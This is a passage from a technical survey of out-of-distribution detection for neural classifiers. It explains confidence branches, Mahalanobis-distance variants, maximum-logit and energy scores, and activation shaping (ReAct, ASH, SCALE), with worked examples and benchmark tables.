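| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.970 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 1.93 | 0.03 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.730 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

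Lowering c from 0.95 to 0.30 adds about 0.58 to the penalty in both cases. It reduces the classification loss by only 0.07 on the first image but by 1.62 on the second, so training pushes c up for the first and down for the second.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best c for a single image, λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), capped at 1, where p is now the probability of the correct class. For λ = 0.5, the best c stays at 1 until p drops below two thirds, then falls towards one third as p approaches zero. The best c for a training image is therefore never below λ/(1 + λ), however badly the network classifies it.

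DeVries and Taylor needed three additions to make this work. One addressed the problem that c often drifted to 1 for every image as training went on. After each update, they adjusted λ to keep the average of −log c near a fixed budget of 0.3. They raised λ when the average exceeded the budget, which increased the penalty for hints, and lowered it when the average fell short.

Hints also weaken the signal the classifier learns from. In the last row of the table, the loss changes with the correct class's probability at a rate of about 0.4, compared with 10 without a hint. DeVries and Taylor found that networks could rely on the hints instead of learning complicated class boundaries, so they gave hints on only half of each batch.

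The third difficulty is that a large network can learn to classify every training image correctly. The branch then has no errors from which to learn a low c and starts giving low values to easy images, presumably because the confidence penalty must still match the budget. DeVries and Taylor keep some training images difficult by randomly cropping and flipping them and by masking out patches.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

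The training procedure rewards a low c where the classifier errs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) likewise describes the score as large where the model is accurate and small where it is prone to error. The classifier can err even on inputs that resemble its training data. DeVries and Taylor trained a small network on 500 points in a plane, drawn from two classes that overlap when noise is added. The branch gave high values in regions with a single class and low values along the class boundaries, among training points from both classes.

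The training loss does not penalise a high c on inputs far from the training data. If the ape-and-bear classifier often confuses dark, blurry bears with apes, c will be low for those images. For a house number, the branch has to extrapolate, and c could be high or low. c works as an OOD score only if unfamiliar images produce features like those of difficult training images.

This often seems to have been true in DeVries and Taylor's tests. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They pooled the cropped and shrunken versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN with iSUN, so a single threshold had to work for all of them. The table gives the share of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

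| Trained on | Network | MSP | c | ODIN | c with an input step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 15.7% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 20.2% | 11.2% |

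The input step is the same as ODIN's, except that it raises c instead of the softmax score. DeVries and Taylor tuned the step size for both methods on held-out OOD images. The branch beat the MSP throughout, and with the step it beat ODIN on every network except the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. Adding the branch raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 by about 0.2 percentage points. None of the tests set CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so they provide little evidence about performance on near-OOD images, which a classifier may confidently assign to a known class.

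DeVries and Taylor also propose setting the threshold with misclassified validation images in place of OOD data. This made the branch less accurate on all three CIFAR-10 networks. On the DenseNet, its detection error (the average of the two error rates) rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, while the MSP's rose only from 11.6% to 11.8%. The branch therefore beat the MSP on that network only when the threshold was set with OOD images.

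### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, also change how the network is trained, but they start from what a class probability leaves out. A classifier's output is conditional on the input being ID:

p(class | ID, x) = p(class and ID | x) / p(ID | x)

If an odd image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution (ID) and a 9% chance of being an ID dog, the classifier reports 0.09/0.10 = 90% for "dog", although both probabilities are small.

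Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a quotient, zᵢ = sᵢ(x) / g(x). The numerator sᵢ measures how similar the penultimate features are to a weight vector for class i. They tried the inner product, the negative squared distance and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The denominator g is a single number between 0 and 1, computed from the same features and shared by all classes. At test time they use the largest sᵢ, or g itself, as the confidence score.

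Suppose one image has numerators s = (0.8, 0.3) and denominator g = 0.1, and another has s = (0.4, 0.15) and g = 0.05. Dividing s by g gives both images logits of 8 and 3, so they have the same MSP of 0.993, but their largest numerators are 0.8 and 0.4. The denominator acts as a temperature that depends on the input, unlike ODIN's fixed T.

Training uses only the ordinary classification loss, which depends on the quotient, so the two parts need not take on their intended meanings. Hsu and colleagues argue that s tends to stay small for images outside the dense regions of the training data, and that training then lowers the loss by shrinking g. They concede that the structure does not guarantee this. On CIFAR-100, g and the inner-product version did poorly until the researchers added dropout, which randomly switched off 70% of the features during training. The cosine version was the most robust.

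Hsu and colleagues also propose a way to choose the size of ODIN's input step. It works with an already trained classifier too. They try six sizes from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keep the one that gives ID validation images the highest total score after the step. This requires no OOD images or class labels. They rely on ODIN's premise that the step raises ID scores more than OOD scores, but they don't measure how much OOD scores rise when choosing the size.

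The next table gives AUROCs from their experiments, in which no detector was tuned on OOD data. DomainNet contains photographs, sketches and other drawings of 345 kinds of object, and they trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of those kinds.

| Trained on | Test images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 79.0% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
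| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.1% | 85.6% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| DomainNet photographs | Photographs, new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| DomainNet photographs | Sketches, known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | Sketches, new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |

Generalized ODIN clearly outperforms the other methods on the CIFAR-100 tests. On DomainNet, it is worse than the MSP at detecting photographs of new classes but better at detecting sketches of known classes. Sketches of known classes involve only covariate shift, which means that much of what the score detects on DomainNet is a change of style. Generalized ODIN also lowers classification accuracy, from 78.5% to 75.8% for a ResNet on CIFAR-100.

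### The Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis column in that table belongs to a post-hoc detector from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training images through the finished network once and compute two kinds of statistics from the penultimate features h. One is the mean μ_c for each class c. The other is a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, where c is each image's own class. It records how widely the features spread around their class means, and which of them vary together. The confidence score is the negative distance to the nearest class:

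M(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. The expression is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but papers usually omit "squared".

Suppose a network has two features in its penultimate layer and two equally common classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (0, 4). In both classes, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated.

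| Features of the input | Ordinary distance to the nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | about 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 25 | about 1 |

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of the class's members have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6. A threshold at that value accepts the input at (3, 0) and flags those at (0, 2) and (10, 0). The input at (0, 2) is closer to a class mean in Euclidean distance than the one at (3, 0), but it deviates in a direction in which the classes hardly vary. The softmax gives (10, 0) a probability close to 1 of belonging to class A, because the first feature does not affect the choice between A and B.

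The softmax column follows from Lee and colleagues' justification for the method. If the features h in every class are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities that are exactly a softmax over linear functions of h. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in every class's density, so it cancels from the softmax. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, which grows as an input moves away from all the classes together.

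The derivation assumes Gaussian features and derives a softmax from them, so it does not show that a trained softmax classifier has Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues claim only that it might. As evidence, they classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the original network's accuracy.

Two additions improve the detector. One is a small step in the image that raises M, copied from ODIN. The other is to compute a score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ and add them up as Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ. Lee and colleagues fit the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression, a simple classifier trained to tell ID from OOD validation images, using 1,000 of each. The results below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD:

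| Detector | OOD images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| … with the input step | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| … with all layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| … with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance alone did better than the MSP but worse than ODIN. Only the tuned versions beat ODIN, and the full method did so on every pair of datasets that Lee and colleagues tried. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full method detected 91.4% of LSUN scenes, compared with 41.2% for ODIN.

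These results required tuning the detector on OOD images from the same source as the test images. When Lee and colleagues instead tuned it on adversarial versions of ID images, the share of house numbers detected with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. They say their method tuned this way outperforms even ODIN tuned on OOD data, which is true in most of their tests but not for house numbers on three of the four networks trained on CIFAR images.

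In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how much the classes contribute to the score. They replaced the class means with one overall Gaussian and detected OOD images about as well as Lee and colleagues had. They concluded that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence in its prediction. The distance therefore complements softmax scores, and combining it with ODIN improved detection. But a score that works about as well without the classes may be poor at detecting inputs that differ from the training data only in their class.

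### The relative distance for near-OOD inputs

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this weakness when they tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10. To locate it, they split the distance into contributions from the independent directions of Σ:

MD(h) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …

Here l_d is the deviation from the class mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance in that direction. CIFAR-10 images had larger contributions than CIFAR-100 images only in the 120 directions with the greatest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up much of the total and obscured the difference.

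For example, 100 Gaussian directions that carry no information about class each add 1 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance, with a variance of 2. Together they add 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If one informative direction adds 1 for ID inputs and 15 for OOD inputs, the difference of 14 is no larger than the ordinary variation from the other 100 directions.

Ren and colleagues remove the shared part by subtracting a second distance:

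RMD_c(h) = MD_c(h) − MD₀(h)

MD₀ is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to the training features of all classes, the same kind of score that Kamoi and Kobayashi used on its own. The relative score is the smallest RMD_c over the classes. In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall Gaussian is much wider, so the subtraction removes little.

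Their AUROCs cover images, DNA sequences and written requests sorted by intent:

| Network | ID and OOD data | Distance | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Small convolutional network | DNA sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Vision Transformer, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
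| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| BERT, pre-trained only | Requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

On all three networks trained from scratch, the plain distance did worse than the MSP and the relative distance did slightly better. The relative distance's correction made the most difference on pre-trained networks, which had already learned general features from large datasets. It made detection slightly worse for the Vision Transformer after fine-tuning on the ID classes. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features informative about class, which would leave little for the correction to remove.

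The plain distance was also unstable during training. On the DNA sequences, its AUROC reached 66% early, then fell to 53% as test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved with accuracy. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance performs poorly on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, and reports that adjusting the covariance improves both distances.

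### Feature length in large models

With large image models, the plain Mahalanobis distance has a different problem, in that it can miss more OOD images when the network is more accurate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compare two networks trained to recognise ImageNet's thousand classes. On NINCO, a set of OOD photographs cleaned of ID objects, the distance missed 31.3% of images with a Vision Transformer of 84.5% accuracy and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, which has 87.1% accuracy.

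They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors of a class have about the same length. The Vision Transformer's features behave roughly like this, but those of SwinV2-B vary widely in length within and between classes. The classes also differ in how much they spread, so a single covariance matrix fits many of them badly.

If the pooled variance fits a class poorly, the detector accepts some OOD inputs. For example, two equally common classes might have variances of 1 and 9 in a single feature, which gives a pooled variance of 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the tighter class has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16 under that class's own variance, well above the one-dimensional 95% limit of 3.84. Under the pooled variance, the squared distance is only 3.2, so the detector accepts the input.

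Müller and Hein found that, for SwinV2-B, short feature vectors received small distances whether the images were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors and so were mistaken for ID. The same effect explains some failures on black or single-coloured images, which barely activate the network. The distance failed 10 of 17 such synthetic tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a Vision Transformer based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions.

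The paper's correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance, so only the vector's direction counts. With this change, the paper's measure of how far class variances depart from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B, and the detector passed every synthetic test with both networks.

Other post-hoc scores avoid fitting a Gaussian to each class. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance from an input's features, scaled to unit length, to the k-th closest training example, so it can follow classes of any shape. ViM combines the features with the logits. It measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and weighs that against the evidence for the known classes. Müller and Hein compared both with the Mahalanobis scores on 44 ImageNet models. The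 table gives the share of OOD images missed at 95% acceptance of ID images, averaged over five OOD datasets:

| Score | Mean of 44 models | SwinV2-B | Vision Transformer (augreg) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 72.0% |
| KNN | 48.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 67.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 53.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 49.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |
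| Relative distance | 41.8% | 36.9% | 30.8% | 62.5% |
| Relative distance, unit length | 38.9% | 30.6% | 31.5% | 70.4% |

Scaling features to unit length improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 models. The exceptions were the ResNet-50 and two Vision Transformers trained with "augreg", a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein show that the feature lengths of those Transformers were already well behaved, which fits their explanation. Scaling improved the relative distance less, and made it considerably worse on the ResNet-50.

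Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average in the comparison, but it still missed most of the images in SSB-hard, the most difficult of the five datasets for SwinV2-B. It cut the share of missed images there from 81.4% to 62.0%. The MSP missed 63.8%, and the energy score, which uses only the logits, missed 47.8%.

### Predicting failed liver segmentations

A distance in feature space can also serve as an out-of-distribution score for a whole image in segmentation. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2023) uses one to warn clinicians of bad liver outlines on magnetic resonance scans. Clinicians normally check such outlines before planning radiation treatment, but they may check less carefully if the network is nearly always right. In earlier liver segmentation work cited in the paper, clinicians accepted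 96% of the outlines. The two failures involved fluid in the abdomen and a stent, neither of which had appeared in the training data.

Woodland and colleagues trained a Swin UNETR, a Transformer-based segmentation network, on 337 scans from three public datasets and tested it on 27 scans from their own hospital. They scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume it shares with the correct outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes. They labelled the 14 scans that scored below 95% as OOD and the other 13 as ID. The task is therefore to predict failures, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend, and a scan can count as OOD without containing anything new.

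The detector takes features from the network's bottleneck, where the representation of the scan is most compressed. It fits one Gaussian to the features of all the training scans, since a whole scan has no class, and measures how far each new scan's features are from that Gaussian. Even at the bottleneck, a scan has 768 × 8 × 4 × 4 = 98,304 features. Inverting their covariance matrix took 72 minutes, and the inverse filled 75.5 gigabytes.

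The distance was also useless for detection, with an AUROC of 0.51. Training scans had an average distance of about 1,200, while test scans averaged 1.47 billion if the outline was good and 1.52 billion if it was bad. A covariance matrix computed from 337 scans has nonzero variance in at most 336 directions. A new scan also deviates in many of the remaining directions, and dividing by their near-zero variance makes its distance enormous whatever the quality of the outline.

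Woodland and colleagues therefore reduced the number of features first. Averaging neighbouring features raised the AUROC to at most 0.76. Principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, worked best, reaching an AUROC of 0.90 with two components. At a threshold that caught at least 75% of the bad outlines, this detector flagged 8% of the good ones.

Four of the 14 bad outlines still came from scans close to the centre of the training distribution. Their Dice coefficients averaged 88%, compared with 79% for bad outlines from scans further out, so the failures the detector was most likely to miss were milder. Physicians had flagged a separate group of 23 scans for poor image quality, and 18 of these fell more than one standard deviation from the centre.

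The test set is so small that a false positive rate of 8% means one scan out of the 13 with good outlines. Woodland and colleagues also tried eight numbers of components, from 2 to 256, and reported the best result. They apparently chose it using the same 27 scans, so the 90% is probably optimistic. Their follow-up, *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), covers four liver models on magnetic resonance and computed tomography scans. Reducing the dimensionality of the features worked well there too. On raw or averaged features, the distance to the k-th nearest training scan did much better than the Mahalanobis distance and took less computation at that size.

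## Maximum logit, energy and activation shaping

A trained network already outputs logits, so using them requires no training data, unlike computing distances in feature space. Logits also keep the overall level of evidence, which the softmax discards. Several post-hoc detectors therefore compute their scores directly from the logits, and some also modify the features that the last layer uses to compute them.

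### The maximum logit

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the largest logit as a confidence score because of another weakness of the MSP. A classifier that recognises a dog but not its breed splits the probability among the candidate breeds, which lowers the MSP. This problem grows with the number of similar classes, so it is worse on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include many dog breeds, than on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct.

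Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes assigns an image of a dog a logit of 12 for each of three breeds and 0 for every other class. The image's MSP is 0.33. An image of an unfamiliar object with a logit of 9 for one class and 0 for the rest has an MSP of 0.89. The MSP therefore scores the unfamiliar object as more in-distribution than the dog, while the maximum logit, 9 for the object and 12 for the dog, ranks them correctly.

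Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a dataset of scene images in 365 categories. FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% | 68% | 56% |
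| ImageNet | Scenes from Places365 | 79% | 83% | 64% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Scenes from LSUN | 75% | 77% | 66% | 63% |
| ImageNet | Generated blobs | 80% | 79% | 26% | 32% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% | 86% | 72% |
| Places365 | Other kinds of scene | 61% | 64% | 88% | 89% |
| Places365 | Generated blobs | 72% | 98% | 59% | 6% |

On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit raised the mean AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2%, which fits the explanation based on similar classes. On Places365, the mean rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but more than half of that gain came from the blobs. On the hardest test, which used kinds of scenes missing from the training set, the AUROC rose by three points but the false alarms did not fall.

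Another score in the same paper helps to separate the effects of the MSP's two weaknesses. For each class, Hendrycks and colleagues averaged the probability vectors of the validation images that the network assigned to it. This average shows how the probability typically spreads across classes when the network predicts, say, one breed of terrier. Their anomaly score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a new image's probabilities are from the closest of these averages. Its mean AUROC was 85.8% on Places365, the same as the maximum logit's, and 88.7% on ImageNet, where the maximum logit reached 87.2%. Since this score uses only probabilities, much of the gain over the MSP seems to come from handling similar classes better rather than from the overall size of the logits.

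The maximum logit also works for multi-label classifiers, which can assign both "person" and "bicycle" to one image. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such classifiers on the photo datasets PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, and tested them on 20 classes absent from training, including dolphins, sunflowers and croissants. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of about 90% for both classifiers. The average logit reached 48% and 56%, and applying a softmax to the MS-COCO logits lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points. Unlike the softmax loss of an ordinary classifier, a multi-label loss turns each logit into a probability separately, so it controls the logit's absolute level.

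### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits. Their confidence score is the log-sum-exp,

log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)),

the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax. Its negative is the energy, a term borrowed from physics, so familiar images should have low energy. The log-sum-exp is never below the maximum logit and never more than log n above it, and the two scores often rank images alike.

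The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be higher for in-distribution images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have MSPs of 1.00 and 0.99, but log-sum-exps of 11.19 and 7.11.

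They tested the score on Wide ResNets with six OOD datasets for each training set. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images missed.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes from Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 48.5% | 35.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
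| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of six | 51.0% | 33.0% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean of six | 80.4% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 79.6% |
| House numbers | Mean of six | 22.5% | 13.8% | 96.3% | 97.2% |

The paper's main result is an 18-point drop in mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but mean AUROC rose by only one point. On textures, the energy score has a better FPR95 than the MSP but a worse AUROC. It misses fewer textures at the 95% threshold, but those it misses rank above about a quarter of the in-distribution images on average, compared with under a fifth for the MSP. A stricter threshold would therefore remove fewer of them. On CIFAR-100, the energy score still missed nearly three quarters of the OOD images, against 54% for the Mahalanobis distance.

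Liu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1000, as in ODIN, and found that detection got worse as the temperature rose. The energy score at temperature T is T · log Σ exp(zᵢ/T), which approaches a constant plus the average logit when T is large. At high temperature it therefore depends only on the average logit, whereas ODIN's score depends on how far the top logit lies above that average. In the multi-label tests, the average logit was at best barely better than guessing.

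### Does energy track density?

Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. An energy-based model defines the density p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one. If this density matched the training distribution, the log-sum-exp would equal log p(x) plus a constant, and ranking images by energy would rank them by how typical they are.

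The match requires each logit to equal the log of the joint density of image and class, up to one constant shared by all images:

zᵢ(x) = log p(x, i) + C

Adding up the exponentials then gives p(x) times a constant. A classifier can output correct probabilities even if its logits lack this property. The logits log p(i | x) + a(x) produce the same softmax for any function a(x), because a(x) cancels. The training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so it does not constrain a(x), which is the value of the log-sum-exp.

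The logits used earlier to explain ODIN's temperature show the effect. The dog image has logits (8, 6, 0, 0), and the unfamiliar image has (5.2, 2, 2, 2). The last column adds 3 to every logit of the unfamiliar image.

| Score | Dog, ID | Unfamiliar image, OOD | Unfamiliar image, logits + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Softmax at T = 1000 | 0.2511 | 0.2506 | 0.2506 |
| Maximum logit | 8 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
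| Log-sum-exp | 8.13 | 5.32 | 8.32 |

The energy score corrects the MSP's mistake on the original logits. After the shift, however, both the energy score and the maximum logit rank the unfamiliar image above the dog. The high-temperature softmax gives the right order before and after the shift because the shift doesn't affect it.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar data, and for correctly classified images the gradient supports them. The loss pushes the correct logit up by one minus its probability and every other logit down by that logit's own probability. If each logit could move freely, a small step in these directions would change the log-sum-exp in proportion to

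p(correct class) − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

which is never negative when the correct class is on top. Training therefore tends to raise the score on the training images. It doesn't control the score on OOD images, which never enter the loss.

The gradients of the loss with respect to one image's logits sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the loss therefore doesn't change the average of the last layer's class weights, which usually starts near zero, and the average logit should vary little between images. A uniform shift of 3 would then be unusual in such networks, and the maximum logit would rank images much as ODIN does at high temperature without its input step. The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are consistent with this, since ODIN's mean FPR95 was within three points of the energy score's on both. But the steady average comes from the starting weights and the optimiser, and the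 loss would not restore it if something else changed it. A steady average also would not make the score a density, because lengthening a feature vector that favours one class keeps raising that class's logit, even when no training image has a feature vector nearly that long.

Liu and colleagues' comparison with a density model, JEM, suggests that good detection does not depend on tracking density. JEM trains a classifier's logits to model the joint density of images and labels, as interpreting energy in terms of density requires. Its density estimates separated CIFAR-10 from both house numbers and CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.67, while the energy of an ordinary classifier reached 0.91 for house numbers and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that deep generative models can assign high density to OOD images.

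They also propose fine-tuning the network so that its energy separates the two groups, which makes the method a training-based one. The additional loss is

max(0, E(ID image) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))².

The loss uses margins of −23 and −5 for CIFAR-10, so it penalises familiar images whose log-sum-exp is below 23 and outliers, drawn from a large collection of small web images, whose log-sum-exp is above 5. This fixes the level of the log-sum-exp, which the softmax loss leaves free. On CIFAR-10, the loss cut the share of missed OOD images from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure with the same extra data. On CIFAR-100, the share was 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure.

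### ReAct: clipping large activations

Activation shaping keeps the network's weights but changes the penultimate features before the last layer computes logits from them. The detector then scores the new logits, usually by energy. The system can still take its class prediction from the original features.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, clip every feature at an upper limit c:

h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)

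In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation of each unit was nearly the same across units for ImageNet images. For OOD images it varied widely, and some units had very large values. Because a logit is a weighted sum of activations, a few large activations can make it high. For example, if a class gives four features a weight of 1 each, the features (0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9) give a logit of 3.6 and (0.2, 0.1, 4.0, 0.1) give 4.4. Clipping each feature at 1 leaves the first logit unchanged and lowers the second to 1.4.

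Sun and colleagues support this with a model in which activations follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero. In this model, clipping lowers the mean activation more for OOD images if their activations vary more and have a longer tail of large values. Sun and colleagues set c at a percentile of the activations on familiar images and chose the percentile using images of pure noise, not the kinds of photograph used in the test. The table shows how the choice of percentile affects results for the ImageNet ResNet-50, averaged over four OOD datasets.

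| Share of activations clipped | OOD images missed | AUROC | Classification accuracy with clipped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| Top 1% | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| Top 20% | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| Top 35% | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Top 90% | 74.7% | 57.6% | 1.2% |

Clipping the top tenth of the feature values nearly halved the share of missed images, but clipping the top third made detection worse than not clipping at all. ReAct cut the share of missed plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist from 55.7% to 20.4%, but the share of missed textures only from 53.7% to 47.3%. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, the mean share of missed images fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%.

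### ASH and SCALE: pruning and scaling

Two later methods start from the opposite end of the feature vector or from its total. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe both and compare them with ReAct. ASH (activation shaping) sets all but the largest activations to zero. It treats the small ones as dispensable detail that gets in the way of detection. The version ASH-P stops there, ASH-B gives all the survivors the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by a factor eʳ. SCALE removes nothing and multiplies the whole vector by that factor. The exponent is

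r = Q / Qₚ,

where Q is the sum of all activations and Qₚ the sum of those above the p-th percentile of the same vector. The table applies the operations to two feature vectors, each with a sum of 8, clipping at 2 for ReAct and keeping the larger half for ASH.

| Operation | Concentrated features | Spread-out features |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5) |
| ReAct | (2, 2, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2, 1.8, 1.5) |
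| ASH-P | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.2, 0, 0) |
| ASH-S | (12.5, 9.4, 0, 0) | (13.7, 12.1, 0, 0) |
| SCALE | (12.5, 9.4, 1.6, 1.6) | (13.7, 12.1, 9.9, 8.2) |

SCALE multiplies the concentrated vector by 3.1 and the spread-out one by 5.5, so it helps detection if familiar images have more spread-out features. ReAct also helps in that case, because it removes more from a concentrated vector. Pruning alone has the opposite effect, because it removes 1 from the concentrated vector's sum and 3.3 from the spread-out vector's sum.

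The argument for SCALE uses the same kind of truncated Gaussian as Sun and colleagues' model. It assumes that familiar images have a higher mean activation than unfamiliar ones and about the same variance. If the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is also higher for familiar images, there is some percentile above which the activations make up a smaller share of the total for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Scaling then separates the two groups better, and pruning harms detection.

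Guglielmo and Masana report the following AUROCs from OpenOOD for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SSB-hard and NINCO are OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, and the mean also includes a fifth dataset. FPR95 is again the share of ID images flagged.

| Method, with energy | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 72.1% | 79.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
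| ReAct | 73.0% | 81.7% | 96.3% | 92.8% | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| ASH-P | 71.9% | 80.7% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 85.4% | 46.0% |
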